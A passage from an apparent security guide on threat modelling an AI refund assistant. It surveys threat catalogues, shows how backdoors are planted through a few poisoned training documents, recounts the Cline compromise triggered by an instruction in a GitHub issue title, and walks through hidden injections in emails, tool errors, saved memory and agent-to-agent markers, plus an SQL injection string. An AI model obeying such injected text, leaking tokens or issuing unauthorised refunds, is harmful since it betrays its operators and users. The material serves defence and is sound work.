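Anthropomorphization and missing security engineering are mistakes by the people who build the system, so they are not strictly threats. Shostack intends the items as prompts for finding specific threats and warns that a threat may not fit neatly under any of them. The false approval in the delivery note, for instance, could come up under prompt injection or over-reliance.

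PHANTOM-B is for people who call a model, so it deliberately omits threats to those who train one. It also leaves out defences, which Shostack thinks change faster than the threats. It favours practical problems over coverage of the academic literature, and does not try to be the authoritative source on any threat. Shostack presents no trial of the list and suggests that readers judge it by using it. None of the eight items is specifically about stored memory, which is a further weakness for agents. A team could work through all of them and still overlook crossing 10, where a note from one case enters the next.

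### Other lists

OWASP publishes two lists that come closest to PHANTOM-B in length. OWASP (2026) released the current list for language model applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs)
4. supply chain risks
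5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching)
10. improper output handling

OWASP's December 2025 list for agents suits the refund assistant better. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes an incident or pattern behind each entry. The entries include misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, and poisoned memory, which would lead a team to crossing 10. Some entries do not need an attacker, such as errors that spread through automated processes and agents that act on their own against their operators' wishes.

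MITRE's ATLAS is a much larger catalogue of attack methods. It sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at each stage) and techniques (the ways of getting it). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, up from 66 a month earlier, along with 42 case studies. MITRE has added a filter that helps users separate established threats from emerging ones, and it now updates ATLAS monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a copy from last year is well out of date.

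With ATLAS, a team takes one known attack at a time and checks whether each step would work on its product. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid start instead from the weaknesses a team has already found and record what power each one gives an attacker over eight kinds of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, and the criteria and results of validation.

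The method also grades how much control an attacker has. A payment company that can rewrite its tool description fully controls that description, but it controls only part of the model's input, and through that input it can only influence the output. Once the retailer has recorded this, it can reuse the entry when analysing any later attack that depends on influencing the output. A team can also use the method to state its assumptions about a supplier's model without seeing inside it.

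MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, has seven layers and focuses on agents and their interactions. Aviv and colleagues used it to analyse AP2. They described four kinds of attacker, eleven attack surfaces and six goals, then identified 48 threats. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the user ends up approving the higher limit in a transaction where every signature is valid.

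The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning has published a risk analysis that Shostack considers best for people who train language models. Shostack also rates most of these lists for effort, as shown below, though Shostack wrote one of the lists.

| List | Most useful to | Effort to learn | Effort to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Teams that call a language model | Low | Low |
| OWASP, language models | Developers | Low | Medium |
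| OWASP, agents | Teams whose model has tools and memory | Not rated | Not rated |
| ATLAS | Teams tracing known attacks step by step | High | High |
| Asset-centred modelling | Teams that build on other people's models and data | Not rated | Not rated |
| MAESTRO | Teams with several agents | Very high | High |
| Berryville risk analysis | People who train language models | High | High |

For a system as small as the refund assistant, a team could reasonably start by applying STRIDE to the whole system diagram and PHANTOM-B to the model, then check the results against the OWASP list for agents. ATLAS becomes worth the effort when the team needs to know how a particular attack unfolds.

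### How much the lists miss

A long list of threats can still miss important ones. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two industrial teams analysed the same system, one with STRIDE and the other with eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, four of them high-priority. The eSTRIDE team documented only 13, but these included the same four and another four that were high-priority. Only one team used each method, so the difference may be due to the people involved. The researchers judged none of the recorded threats incorrect, so checking the STRIDE team's 27 entries for errors would not have revealed the four high-priority threats it missed.

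*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used software with deliberate flaws. One test application was a practice bank with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which automatically applies STRIDE to a diagram, covered 35 of the 63 and missed all ten AI flaws. The researchers' own tool, which gives GPT-5 the diagram and several threat lists, covered 46. Two further configurations with extra documentation covered 54 and 52, and merging them raised the total to 58, including all ten AI flaws.

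The study measured only coverage, so a tool that listed a very large number of threats could have scored just as well. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the study's tool could draw on the OWASP and ATLAS lists, and a better checklist may explain much of the difference on the AI flaws. The gain from merging is more immediately useful, since any team can have two people list threats separately and then compare their lists.

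Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue of 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE threats. Its 124 entries matched 32 of the 48, 13 of them only partly. Two outside reviewers examined the 16 it missed and concluded that all were valid and distinct. STRIDE-GPT missed only one of nine threats about who has authority to act, but four of ten that distort the meaning of a transaction and four of seven that involve gaps in accountability. The comparison relies on the researchers' own catalogue, which may be incomplete.

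Reference lists do have such gaps. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three language models on 24 systems with 745 known threats, in which the models suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list. The models' output lacked the depth of expert threat models, though the models (o1, o3 and Sonnet) are now old. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports cruder failures, including invented references, answers with no valid STRIDE letter and explanations that contradicted the letter given. A person has to review drafts like these, which uses up some of the time they save.

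Gaps in a list carry over into the defences that people build from it. Zhang and Jiang built a system that screens an agent's actions and tested it on two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, a collection of generic criminal requests, it caught all 176 harmful cases and raised no false alarms on 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, it stopped four of the 27 tasks in which injected text turns an agent against its own user or deployer, including only one of the ten that involved financial harm.

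Zhang and Jiang do not conclude that harm to the deployer is inherently harder to detect. They had derived many of the system's rules from AgentHarm, where agents run scripts and read files, so those rules did not cover tools that send money or email. A general-purpose language model with no such rules caught 62.7 per cent of the harmful cases in AgentHarm and 59.3 per cent (16 of 27) in AgentDojo.

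That comparison is weaker than it looks because, in the AgentDojo test, the general-purpose model read a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's tool call. A stated plan to steal is much easier to recognise than an ordinary-looking payment to an unfamiliar account. But the explanation about tool names is convincing even without the comparison. The perfect score mostly showed that the rules fitted the benchmark they came from, and a retailer relying on that score would have had little protection against fraudulent refunds.

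### Ranking the threats

No team can deal with every line in its table at once. Teams have traditionally ranked the lines by multiplying impact by likelihood, which gives an expected loss. Microsoft argues in its 2026 guidance that this does not work for systems at massive scale, because a low likelihood makes severe failures look negligible. It recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to shape the response. Rare but severe failures might go to human reviewers, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

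Consider a failure that happens once in a million interactions. Over a billion interactions, the expected number of failures is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000.

If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A retailer that handles a thousand emails a day would average 0.365 such failures a year, with about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a given year.

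These figures are consistent with multiplying likelihood by impact, as long as the likelihood covers the whole period and not a single interaction. If each failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is $5 million over the billion interactions and $1,825 a year for the retailer, so the large service has an obvious reason to act. Microsoft makes a stronger case about the pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely, particularly since the behaviour of AI systems can drift. Estimates from ordinary traffic also fail against an attacker, as with the test code on the refund form.

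Expected loss is still useful when money is short. Suppose the retailer has $20,000 to spend this year and two problems that would each take the whole budget to fix. One is a possible leak of the entire order database, which would cost $2 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. The other is that the retailer overpays 5 per cent of its 50,000 annual refunds by $30 each. The expected losses this year are $200 from the leak and $75,000 from the refunds. If the retailer ranked the problems by impact alone, it would spend the budget on preventing the leak and keep losing $75,000 a year on refunds.

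The 1 in 10,000 estimate is the weak point. If the true chance of a leak were 1 in 20, its expected loss would be $100,000 and the order would reverse. Good estimates of likelihood are scarce for AI systems, and the OWASP ranking illustrates this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked seventh overall despite being among the leading risks by number of incidents. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP gave the incident data only a quarter of the weight.

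OWASP says few clean examples of injection reach public databases because teams work hard to stop it. That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for any risk that experts overestimate, and we can't tell from the incident counts whether injection is being held back by defences or is overestimated.

Severity seems easier to agree on. Aviv and colleagues had eight people rate a selection of their threats using a detailed scoring guide, and the ratings matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. But the bands are broad, and one measure of agreement that corrects for chance had a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

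Expected loss also treats a small chance of ruin like any other loss, which is a mistake for a company that could not survive the leak, and it is a poor guide where people could be injured. Microsoft recommends setting clear boundaries for what a system must never do. The retailer could set these first, such as never refunding more than the customer paid or sending one customer's details to another. It could then spend the rest of its budget where each dollar reduces expected loss the most. Where it does not know a likelihood, it could use a range and investigate further if the range is wide enough to change its priorities.

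## How adversarial input gets in

Most of the threats in the refund assistant's table begin with words or data that somebody outside the company wrote. Some of it comes in while the assistant works. The rest gets in long before the first email arrives, because the supplier trained its model on public web text and the retailer's programmers install tools that other people wrote.

### Training data

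To reach a model through its training data, an attacker must control some of the documents the supplier collects. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict those documents along with billions of others, so the attacker's documents change the model slightly. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share.

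The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, or 72 models in all.

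Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, they compared the perplexity of each model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

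The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of that data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

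The study is good evidence that a bigger training set does not weaken the effect of poisoned documents, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. But producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether a similar number of documents could make an agent do something complicated, such as approving refunds for one group of customers. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive, and earlier evidence is mixed. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

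A planted trigger can pass ordinary tests because testers have no reason to type it. Suppose the retailer tries out a new model on 10,000 old emails, and the trigger is a string of eight random letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings, so the old emails almost certainly do not contain the trigger. Even 10,000 deliberate guesses would have only about a 1 in 21 million chance of finding it. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally. The models' scores on standard benchmarks also stayed about the same. The retailer's refund form had a similar fault in its four-letter test code, but a programmer could find that one by reading the form's source code.

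Inspecting the training data is more promising. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens should be fairly easy to filter out. Subtler poison may not be easy to filter, since other researchers have made models learn a response that never appeared in the training data. A retailer that rents its model cannot inspect the training data.

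### Downloaded weights and third-party tools

A retailer that ran its own model would probably download the weights. Whoever publishes that file controls every number in it, so an attacker who publishes weights doesn't need to plant documents for a crawler to collect. They could fine-tune a good open model on poisoned examples and publish the result under a plausible name, and the harness would load it like any other model. The usual check on a download is a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but not whether the publisher poisoned the model.

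Tools from outside increasingly contain instructions as well as code. *APEX* (2026) describes "skills", which package written instructions for a model with helper programs and saved data. A virus scanner can check the programs for known malicious code, but the instructions are ordinary English, and a harmful one can have the same form as a useful one.

An attacker can also alter a familiar tool at its usual source. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, an AI coding assistant, on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, and the package differed only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the package was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised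 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Checking who published the package would not have helped, because the attacker used Cline's own publishing token. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the same method to install any other program.

The attacker got that token through another AI agent. Cline had set up a model to sort its GitHub bug reports. The model could run commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening a report. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the break-in to a report from 28 January. Its title mentioned a performance problem and then added an instruction to install a certain package before continuing. This is a prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it act against its operator's or user's wishes.

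Installing the package ran the attacker's code on the temporary machine where the agent worked. That machine had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache with the process that built each night's release, and that process could read the publishing token. By Cline's account, an attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, replace them with doctored ones, and wait for the nightly process to load them. Bargury, who had to infer parts of this chain because the attacker's scripts are no longer online, concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

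Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and got no answer. Cline removed the bug-sorting agent within half an hour of Khan publishing the details on 9 February, but when it replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. A diagram might have helped earlier if it had traced the whole path from a stranger's bug report title to the release process, because the agent had few permissions of its own and would have looked fairly harmless.

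### The user's message

In the simplest form of prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model, who controls the whole message and can reword it after each reply. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2025, counted 17 papers on this direct form of attack.

A direct attack need not involve any trickery and can depend only on the agent treating a request as a specification. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of GitHub for text that AI agents can see but people cannot. In one case, the owner of a small game program let players suggest features and had a coding agent build them. A player asked for a new command that would also award that player a million points, and asked the agent to keep the award secret during review.

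A refund request works in much the same way. The customer is supposed to say what they want and the assistant to act on it within the policy. Validation can reject an email that is too long or has no order number, but it has no basis for rejecting a clear, polite and relevant request for too much money.

### Documents and email

An injection is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads while working. The attacker only has to leave text where the model will find it, such as in a web page, a shared document or a delivery note. Wang and colleagues counted 20 papers on indirect attacks.

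People and models often see different versions of the same document. In July 2026 somebody filed a bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool, about access keys that contain special characters. The report's raw text also contained a comment addressed to the agent that checks for duplicate reports. GitHub does not display the comment, so a person who read the page to check on the agent would have seen nothing wrong. The comment described a made-up maintenance procedure and gave a command for copying an access token, in encoded form, to a place where a later step might reveal it.

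Email has similar hiding places. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) constructs an attack for a setting where the agent receives an email's metadata and body, but the ordinary mail program displays only the body. If the retailer's clerk reviewed such an email before approving a refund, the clerk would not see all the text that influenced the model.

MITRE's advice to accept only input that conforms to a strict specification is hard to apply here, since nobody can write a specification for a customer's complaint. Searching for suspicious phrases instead can produce mostly false alarms. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 such phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many were people discussing prompt injection, or phrases that happened to match. Attackers can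 also evade the search by rewording their instructions, since no list can cover every wording.

Language models can classify text by its meaning as well as its wording, but they also made many errors. Nakibly and Babo used one model to screen the hidden text and a stronger one to examine whatever the first had flagged. After a further step removed standard text from projects' own templates, 1,019 items were still labelled "attack". Manual review confirmed 32 of them and found 11 more attacks that the models had put in a milder category.

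Attacks are hard to filter out partly because harmless items far outnumber them. The researchers searched 142.7 million items and confirmed 43 attacks. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 10,000 would raise about 14,000 false alarms on those items, or more than 300 for every confirmed attack.

### Tool results and tool descriptions

A tool result can contain text written by a stranger, such as the delivery note in an order record. The service that returns the result can also add its own text.

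In late 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, put a request for information from AI agents in its error responses. A developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool, and after about an hour some ordinary queries began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the error responses contained a long block of English text written for the agent, with a request for the computer's login name, its public address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. None of this was relevant to the queries. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, described it as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop writing such measures as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

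The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the company's own address. The response was also correctly formatted. These checks establish where a message came from and whether a program can read it, but not whether the sender is entitled to give the agent orders. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains the difference in terms of authority. A tool's provider has the authority to return data, and a web page's author has the authority to decide what is on the page, but neither role includes the authority to change the user's task.

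Tool descriptions are even harder to check. Suppose an attacker breaks into the outside payment company and adds a sentence to its tool description saying that every refund call must include the customer's home address in the comment field. The model then produces calls that leak addresses. These calls would pass validation, because the harness normally checks calls against the tool's description, which the attacker has changed. *APEX* lists recent research on attacks through the descriptions and responses of tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

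### Saved memory and other agents

An injection can also reach a later case through a saved note, at crossing 10. *The Devil is in the Context* includes a version of its email attack that writes to the agent's saved memory. A filter on incoming email would not check the note. A filter on notes might also miss it, because the model tends to paraphrase, which may remove the suspicious wording. By then the text is a note that the company's own assistant wrote, retrieved from the company's database.

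Messages between agents have a similar weakness. The retailer might add a second agent that screens orders for fraud and writes "checked" on each one that passes. If customers can write in the same place, they can mark their own orders "checked".

Many software projects already coordinate their agents like this. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 hidden texts in GitHub reports and comments, and two thirds of them (1,519) were projects' messages to their own agents. The agents used them to claim tasks, hand over work and record progress, and this use grew fivefold between June and September 2026. The messages are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check, and an attacker would gain the most by forging those.

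### One email, from inbox to refund

Suppose a customer buys a $40 kettle from the retailer as order 5512, then emails to complain that it leaks. The email also says, in white text on a white background below the complaint, that the finance department has already approved a $900 refund. The retailer's assistant has ordinary validation at each step.

| Component | What happens | What the check finds |
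|---|---|---|
| Inbox | The email arrives | A genuine sender and no virus |
| Harness | It converts the email to plain text and adds it to the context window | Text of normal length |
| Model | It outputs a request to look up order 5512 | A real tool and a real order that belongs to this customer |
| Order database | It returns the record, which gives $40 as the amount paid | An accurate record |
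| Model | It outputs a refund call for $900 | A correctly formatted call with a number as the amount |
| Refund service | It pays $900 | Valid company credentials |
| Notes store | It saves a note that finance approves larger refunds for this customer | A note from the company's own assistant |
| Outgoing mail | It sends a polite confirmation | The right customer's address |

Converting the email to plain text removes the white lettering, which was a sign that something was wrong, so the hidden sentence then looks like any other. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested injections from real web pages on 13 models and found that some smaller models followed up to 8 per cent of them in plain text, compared with roughly 1 per cent or less when the page's structure was kept.

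When the model writes the refund call, its context window contains both the $40 from the database and the $900 from the email. A good model would often detect the conflict and refer it to a person. When it doesn't, the attack succeeds, because every other component checks only its own step and finds no error there.

### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

The attacks that arrive during use have a common cause, which David C set out for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection is an old attack on websites. In both prompt injection and SQL injection, the attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. David C argues that this resemblance is dangerous because it leads experienced security people to expect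 the same fix to work.

Suppose the retailer's website lets customers list their orders by typing an email address. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting the address between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[what the customer typed]'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the first quotation mark early, and the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

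One always equals one, so the condition is true for every order and the visitor gets the whole list. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the programmer leaves a gap and sends the typed text separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the query before it inserts the user's input, so it searches for a customer whose email address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This works for every possible input, so the programmer does not have to recognise an attack to stop it. It is one of the few cases where a team can fully meet the requirement that a property hold for every *x* in *A*.

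A parameterised query works because the database accepts two separate things:

result = run(query, value)

A language model accepts only one sequence and calculates a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | instructions + email + order record)

The plus signs mean that the harness has joined the texts end to end. There is no separate slot for the email. Developers can put markers around it and train the model to give more weight to the company's instructions, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the training only changes the probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe injected text as competing for the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one.

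David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Making each request carry the user's own permission, as Hardy proposed, can fix an ordinary confused deputy. But nobody can attach such a permission to a sentence in an email and be sure it limits how the sentence affects the model's output.

Because models only predict the next token, nothing in them enforces the distinction between data and instructions, so a developer has no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. Models might still learn to tell the two apart very reliably. David C concludes that developers should limit the damage a confused model can do. The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

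### How common the attacks are

Injections on the public web are rare and mostly crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about ten per million addresses. Site operators planted four fifths of these on their own sites. Across this archive and two smaller sources, the aims included keeping AI systems away from content, identifying AI visitors and promoting a business. About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. The researchers found candidates by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed attacks in unusual wording, which are likely to be more sophisticated.

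Google scanned similar archives and published its results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reported only the percentage, so the growth may be from a very low base. The archives also leave out most social media.

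Security companies describe a more serious threat. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes live web pages whose hidden text tried to make agents send payments or reveal private information. One page advertised military-style glasses in what Unit 42 considers a scam. Its hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, much like the false approval from the retailer's finance department. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had fooled an advertising checker in real use. In *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, Tarre (2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen criminals selling injection tools by subscription. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so their reports call for some caution, but they are also well placed to see attacks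 that a public archive would miss.

On GitHub, attacks are even rarer but more targeted. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 43, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration first. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or access tokens. When the researchers replayed the attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19 per cent of them.

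These counts measure attempts, which are a poor guide to damage. Nakibly and Babo counted only text that people cannot see, so their census would have left out the instruction that reached Cline's agent, which was in a visible title. That instruction led to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered program.

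## Choosing controls for each boundary

The retailer paid a $900 refund in response to the kettle email because nothing outside the model compared the amount with the order. The retailer could look for a model that detects the contradiction more often, or it could have the refund service reject any amount above what the customer paid. Training, markers around untrusted text and filters make an email less likely to fool the model, while permissions, fixed limits, separation of tasks and approval by a person can still prevent or limit the harm when one does. It makes sense to use both kinds of control, but a company needs fixed limits to calculate the most it could lose.

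### Making the model harder to fool

Training a model to favour its operator's instructions can work very well against known attacks. *Trident* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no other defence, resisted all 909 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The paper also introduces a harder set, ReplanInject, in which the injection sits inside content the agent has to read to do its job. Attacks from this set succeeded against the same model in 12.9 per cent of runs.

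Developers can also put untrusted text inside tags, or repeat the user's request after it. When Zhang and Lu tried repetition with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 46.7 to 35.8 per cent, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose from 70.9 to 88.8 per cent. Repetition is therefore worth using, but an attack that works about a third of the time is still a serious problem for any system that pays out money.

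Filters are meant to catch the injection before the model reads it, but they often prevent the agent from finishing its task. In the same test, a filter called PIGuard cut attack success to 1.2 per cent, but under attack the agent finished only 18.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 61.3 per cent with no defence. Some filters discard a whole tool result when they detect anything malicious in it. For the refund assistant, that would remove the complaint about the kettle.

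An attacker can also try again. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, a rate that counts as failure in web security. If each malicious email had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Attackers who study the filter can improve those odds.

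*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains the weakness of prompt instructions with an old test from operating systems research. A control is dependable if nobody can bypass or alter it and somebody can verify it. An instruction in the prompt meets none of these conditions, because the model may ignore it, injected text in the same input can override it, and nobody can inspect its effect inside the network. A check outside the model can meet all three, but it only protects the path it sits on, and if the check is itself a language model, it also processes the attacker's text.

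### Which powers to keep apart

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three, because there has to be something to steal, the injected text has to reach the model, and the stolen data has to get out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

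The refund assistant has all three parts of the trifecta, with private data in its order records, untrusted content in its inbox and a way to send data out through its replies. Outbound communication is the hardest to block, since an agent that can load an image or offer a link can put stolen data in the web address. The trifecta doesn't cover a false refund, because no data is stolen.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

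- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If the task needs all three, the agent's actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, the owner of an email assistant could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it without access to private data, or have a person check each message to anyone outside a trusted list.

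The retailer can't choose who writes to it, and its assistant needs access to orders to settle refunds, so the retailer can limit only the third property. It can do this by restricting replies to the customer's address on file and making the refund service validate every payment.

Meta's rule counts properties per session, so an attacker could use the notes store to get around it. One session could read a hostile email and save a note, and a later session with no inbox access could read that note and issue a refund. Each session has only two of the properties if the company treats its own notes as trusted, so it should treat them as untrusted input. Meta warns that following the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, or against a user who blindly confirms a warning.

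A third rule is that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. David C takes this rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant reads a customer's email, it should be able to do what that customer could do on the website, such as see their own orders and request a refund, but not grant the refund. This avoids the problem with Hardy's compiler, which kept its own authority while acting on a user's request.

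The harness can enforce most of this by taking the customer's identity from the login and limiting every lookup to that customer's orders. When the context window also holds text from somebody else, such as a courier's comment, the safe interpretation is that the assistant keeps only the privileges both people have. If this rule is applied strictly, an agent that reads a stranger's web page is allowed to do almost nothing. Designs that separate reading from acting exist largely to avoid this restriction.

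### What the worst day would cost

David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the model's tools. For the refund assistant, this means assuming that an attacker controls every word its model writes.

Restricting an agent's permissions can stop many attacks, but not those that use only functions the user's task requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test in which seL4, a small operating-system kernel, was set up to refuse any function the task did not need. Of 358 attacks that had succeeded without these restrictions, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a function the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons (the model sometimes ignored the injection on the second run), and 35 still succeeded. A further 17 attacks that had failed without the restrictions succeeded with them, because the model's behaviour varies between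 runs. All 52 successful attacks used only functions that the user's task required. The same was true when a script under the attacker's full control replaced the model.

The restrictions may also have made the agent less able to do ordinary work. It completed 58 per cent of unattacked tasks, compared with 68 per cent without the restrictions, though a difference of that size could be chance.

The refund assistant needs the refund function, so permissions alone leave the $900 refund possible. The company has to limit what each call can do. Suppose it caps refunds at $100 each and 40 a day. Then

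direct loss per day ≤ 40 × $100 = $4,000,

whatever the emails contain and whichever model the company uses.

The bound depends on how refunds are counted. A check that looks at one call at a time will pass every payment in a long series, as *Trident* points out, so the refund service has to keep a running total. If the company runs two copies of the assistant and each has its own counter, the bound rises to $8,000. If the counter resets at midnight, an attacker can take 40 refunds just before and 40 just after. The bound is also daily, so how quickly staff notice an attack matters as much as the bound itself. An attack that nobody notices over a three-day weekend could cost $12,000.

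Two further checks reduce what a thief can gain. If the service never refunds more than the customer paid, a thief can get at most $40 for a $40 kettle. If it sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, someone who takes over a customer's mailbox can't collect the money. Neither check lowers the $4,000, because a saboteur could still have the assistant refund 40 innocent customers.

Short-lived credentials also help protect the cap. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that an agent hold no lasting secrets and get a credential for each operation from a separate service. A credential stolen from the logs is then of little use, whereas Cline's publishing token was still active when it was found. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing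 which actions are authorised. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes that the harness check each tool call against authority stored outside the conversation. The harness would then accept a claim such as "finance has approved this" only if the finance system held a record of the approval.

The $4,000 covers only money paid out as refunds. Other harms need controls of their own.

| Harm the cap does not bound | Crossing | Control outside the model | What remains |
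|---|---|---|---|
| A reply reveals another customer's address | 6 | Lookups limited to the logged-in customer; replies only to the address on file | A thief in the customer's mailbox sees that customer's orders |
| A reply promises terms the policy does not allow | 6 | Fixed wording for anything about policy or money | The model picks the wrong wording |
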